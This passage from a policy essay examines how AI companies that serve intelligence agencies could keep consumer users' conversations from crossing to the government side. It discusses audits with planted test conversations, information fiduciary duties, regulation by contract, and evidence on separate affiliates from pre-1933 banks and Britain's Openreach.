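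| Have a government-side engineer try to open a test conversation | Broken access controls | Routes nobody thought to try |
| Plant invented conversations on the consumer side and search for them on the government side | Shared databases and bulk copying | A search for one real user |
| Pick entries from the access log and ask for the reason | Habitual snooping | Rare leaks, and access that nobody logged |
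| Trace the training data of every model supplied to an agency | Models trained on conversations | Conversations mislabeled as something else |

An auditor could partly make up for the lack of markings by planting fake conversations. She could invent a user with a rare disease who lives on a street that doesn't exist. If the street's name appeared in an agency project's files, the conversation must have crossed the barrier. She could also ask the agency's model about the street, but she would need to plant the name many times, because models seldom memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

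Checking the log is more likely to catch repeated misuse than a single leak. Suppose employees opened 10,000 conversations last year, 100 of them without a legitimate reason. An auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only one had been opened improperly, the chance would be 3%. She would do better to concentrate on risky cases, such as conversations opened by people who later joined a government project.

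Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. To inspect the government side, the auditor needs a security clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw. Even with a clearance, she can't publish much of what she finds. If she discovered that the company had handed over conversations under a Section 702 directive, she couldn't tell users.

An outside auditor may not need to see much of the government side. Users' conversations start on the consumer side, where most of the work is unclassified, so an auditor without a clearance could monitor the ways they could leave it. She could publish how many employees can open conversations, how many wall-crossings the company approved, and how many of her tests failed. A second auditor, with a clearance, could check the channel for secret legal orders and report to a court. Users would still have to trust the second auditor, but for a much smaller part of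 the system. Remote attestation could let users check some of the rest of the system themselves.

### A legal duty of loyalty

An auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but those rules may suit an agency better than the company's users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed a legal duty that would also apply to the company's choice of rules. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. As Khan and Pozen explain in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Balkin would impose similar duties on companies such as Facebook and Google, which he calls information fiduciaries.

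Suppose an intelligence agency that buys an AI company's models suggests that the company keep deleted conversations for a year instead of a month. An information barrier wouldn't stop the company from agreeing, because nobody has moved any information. Under a duty of loyalty to users, the executives couldn't agree just to please a customer, and a user could sue if they did. A fiduciary law could give AI users the kind of right that Prince Jefri used to stop KPMG's work for his government.

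Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, think the idea of information fiduciaries promises too much. In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argue that it "could cure at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They think even that would undercut directors' duties to shareholders or weaken the principles of fiduciary law. A doctor can earn a living without acting against her patients, but a company that makes its money by studying users to sell advertising has a conflict of interest in its basic business.

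The *General Defense* rejects the claim that the proposal is incompatible with corporate law. Directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as limits on pollution, and a fiduciary statute would be another such law. This answers the objection, but judges would still have to decide case by case what loyalty to a user requires.

AI assistants fit Balkin's comparison better than social networks do, because people confide in them much as they would in a doctor. A company funded by subscriptions also has less reason to exploit what users tell it than one funded by advertising. A large government contract weakens that advantage because the company then has a second customer to please.

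Khan and Pozen's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that the proposal invites "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power and distracts from stronger regulation. A company could advertise its fiduciary status mainly to reassure people, as some banks did with their information barriers.

A duty of loyalty also wouldn't let an AI company refuse a warrant, which doctors have to obey too. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something closer to a legal privilege, so that talking to an AI would be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. A privilege limits what a court can demand or use as evidence. It would help a user in a lawsuit, but an intelligence agency may never need to use her conversation in court.

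### Statute or contract?

Legislatures were considering fiduciary bills by 2021, but the United States still has no general privacy law. Contracts between AI companies and the government have set many of the limits instead. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement was never designed for questions such as domestic surveillance.

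Part of her case is about bargaining power. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. He also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. A company that wants the contract has to start negotiations from those terms.

Enforcement is also weak. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a ChatGPT user generally can't enforce OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor with an objection usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many AI deals seem to use a more flexible type of agreement that gives the company only the remedies it negotiated. The company may not even be able to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would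 use its powers to keep the model until it found a replacement.

The EFF concludes that privacy should rest on laws passed by Congress and enforced by courts, not on the goodwill of chief executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees at least in part. He said of the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

The best argument for contracts is that companies can change them in days, as OpenAI did after the criticism of its Pentagon deal. They could therefore protect users whose conversations are at risk this year sooner than legislation could. The bill to restrict purchases of personal data never passed the Senate.

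Contracts and statutes can be used together. A company can promise today, in its contract with users, that it won't volunteer conversations to any government, but only a statute can bind every company and survive a change of management. Congress could remove much of the present uncertainty with a narrow statute stating that the Stored Communications Act covers conversations with AI assistants.

### Did investors trust separate companies more?

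A more drastic option is to put the government work in a separate company. The best evidence on whether outsiders find this reassuring comes from American banks before 1933, which could lend to a business and also sell its bonds to the public. A bank that privately knew a borrower was failing could sell the borrower's bonds to investors and have the borrower repay the bank with the money.

Some banks sold bonds through an internal department, while others used an affiliate, a separate company with its own capital and board. *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995; final version 1997) compared the prices investors paid for bonds from each. Investors who suspected a bank of unloading bad loans on them would pay less for the bonds it sold.

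Kroszner and Rajan's sample contained 422 industrial bonds issued between 1925 and 1929, according to *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006). After adjusting for other differences, they found that the affiliates' bonds yielded 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points less than the departments' bonds. On a $10 million bond, that would save the borrower roughly $12,000 to $23,000 a year. The departments seemed to sell bonds from better companies, so weaker borrowers don't explain the higher yields on their bonds.

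Banks also moved toward affiliates during this period. Among national banks in the securities business, 18% used separate units in 1923 and 48% did in 1931 (dos Santos 1997, *Securities Activities in Banking Conglomerates*). Kroszner and Rajan think regulation doesn't explain the shift. But dos Santos points out that affiliates could deal in shares and open offices across state lines, which national banks could not. Banks therefore had good reasons to set up affiliates even if investors' trust didn't matter.

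Puri (1996) reached a different result when she compared both kinds of bank with independent investment banks. Bonds from internal departments had significantly lower yields than the investment banks' bonds, while bonds from affiliates did not, so she found no sign that separation helped. Drucker and Puri say that the two studies used somewhat different samples and methods and that the question needs more research.

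The affiliates may not have been very separate from their banks. According to dos Santos, they tended to have similar names to the banks and main offices in the same building, and they often borrowed from them. Most commonly, the same people owned both companies, and a single certificate typically represented shares in both, so shareholders couldn't sell their shares in one without selling those in the other. He suggests that the studies may disagree because they were based on whether the companies were legally separate, rather than how separate they were in practice.

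Some later evidence suggests that a separate subsidiary isn't enough. When US regulators let banks back into securities underwriting from 1987, they required separate subsidiaries and firewalls. Narayanan, Rangan and Rangan (2001), in *Commercial Bank Underwriting*, found that investors still paid about 4% less for new shares when the issuer's own lender led the sale. The discount disappeared when an independent firm led the sale and the lender only assisted. These findings come from a draft. Drucker and Puri note that the version published in 2004 lacks the comparison because commercial banks had led too few sales. Song (2004) studied 2,345 corporate bonds and found similar yields whether commercial banks led or assisted.

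All these studies measured what investors believed, not whether confidential information crossed the barriers. Bond buyers also had money at stake and could demand a better price if they were suspicious, whereas someone choosing an AI assistant can't ask for a discount to cover the risk that an intelligence agency reads her messages.

### Openreach

Britain's telephone network is an example of a separation that a regulator supervised for years. BT owned the lines into most homes and also sold phone and internet services over them. Its rivals had to rent those lines, so BT could learn their plans from their orders and give its own customers faster repairs.

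In 2005 BT avoided a referral to the competition authorities by promising the regulator, Ofcom, that it would run the network through a separate division. The division, Openreach, opened in January 2006 with its own management and limits on what it could tell the rest of BT. A board that included independent members monitored whether it treated everyone equally.

A decade later, Ofcom concluded that BT could still favor its own businesses by influencing Openreach's big decisions, such as where to invest in new lines. In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company with a mostly independent board. BT still owns Openreach and makes the final decision on its overall budget.

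Openreach's history suggests that limits on information don't remove a conflict of loyalty. Ofcom also had advantages that a supervisor of AI companies would lack. BT's rivals were large companies that could measure repair times and complain, and Ofcom could threaten to seek a complete breakup if BT didn't cooperate.

### What would a separate government AI company still share?

An AI company could move its work for intelligence agencies into a new company with its own staff, offices and computers. The new company would hold none of the private users' conversations, so it could not leak them, and its engineers would have no accounts on the consumer systems. This would separate the work better than having two teams that share a messaging system.

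A separate company would still need a model. Training one from scratch is so expensive that it would almost certainly license one from the consumer company, so that model would have to be one that was never trained on private conversations. The two companies might also use the same cloud provider.

If a new company served the intelligence agencies but had the same owners as the consumer company, those owners would still profit from pleasing the agencies. Selling the new company, as PwC did with its government consulting practice, would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it, because the consumer company would still earn license fees that depended on government business.

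Neither version would affect compelled disclosure, because the consumer company would still hold the conversations.

Putting more distance between an AI developer and an agency is likely to make users' conversations safer, but it also lets the developer see less of what the agency does with the model. That is a drawback for people who worry about how agencies use AI. By early 2026, the military was running Claude on classified networks through a system made by Palantir, a defense software company. Tillipman explains that in such arrangements, the AI developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model, because another company's contracts come in between.

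Some people would go further and say that a company that holds millions of private conversations shouldn't supply intelligence agencies at all, even through a licensee. Staying out would remove the company's commercial reason to please the agencies, and users could verify it more easily than a barrier, at least if the contracts were public. This resembles the GAO's view that a firewall between employees can't fix a conflict of interest that involves the whole company.

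The main objection to a separate company is that agencies need the best models, and most of the companies that make them also serve the public. An agency with a worse model might miss an attack or fail to find a flaw in its own networks. Agencies might also turn to a less careful supplier. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

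Licensing answers much of the first point, because an agency can use the best model without dealing directly with the company that holds the conversations. The agency would lose some help from the engineers who built the model, although a few could move permanently to the licensee and give up their access to the consumer side. Altman's point is stronger as an argument about weapons and surveillance than about users' privacy, because a careless supplier with no consumer business has no private conversations to hand over. But xAI also runs Grok, so if it took the work instead, the risk would move from ChatGPT's users to Grok's.
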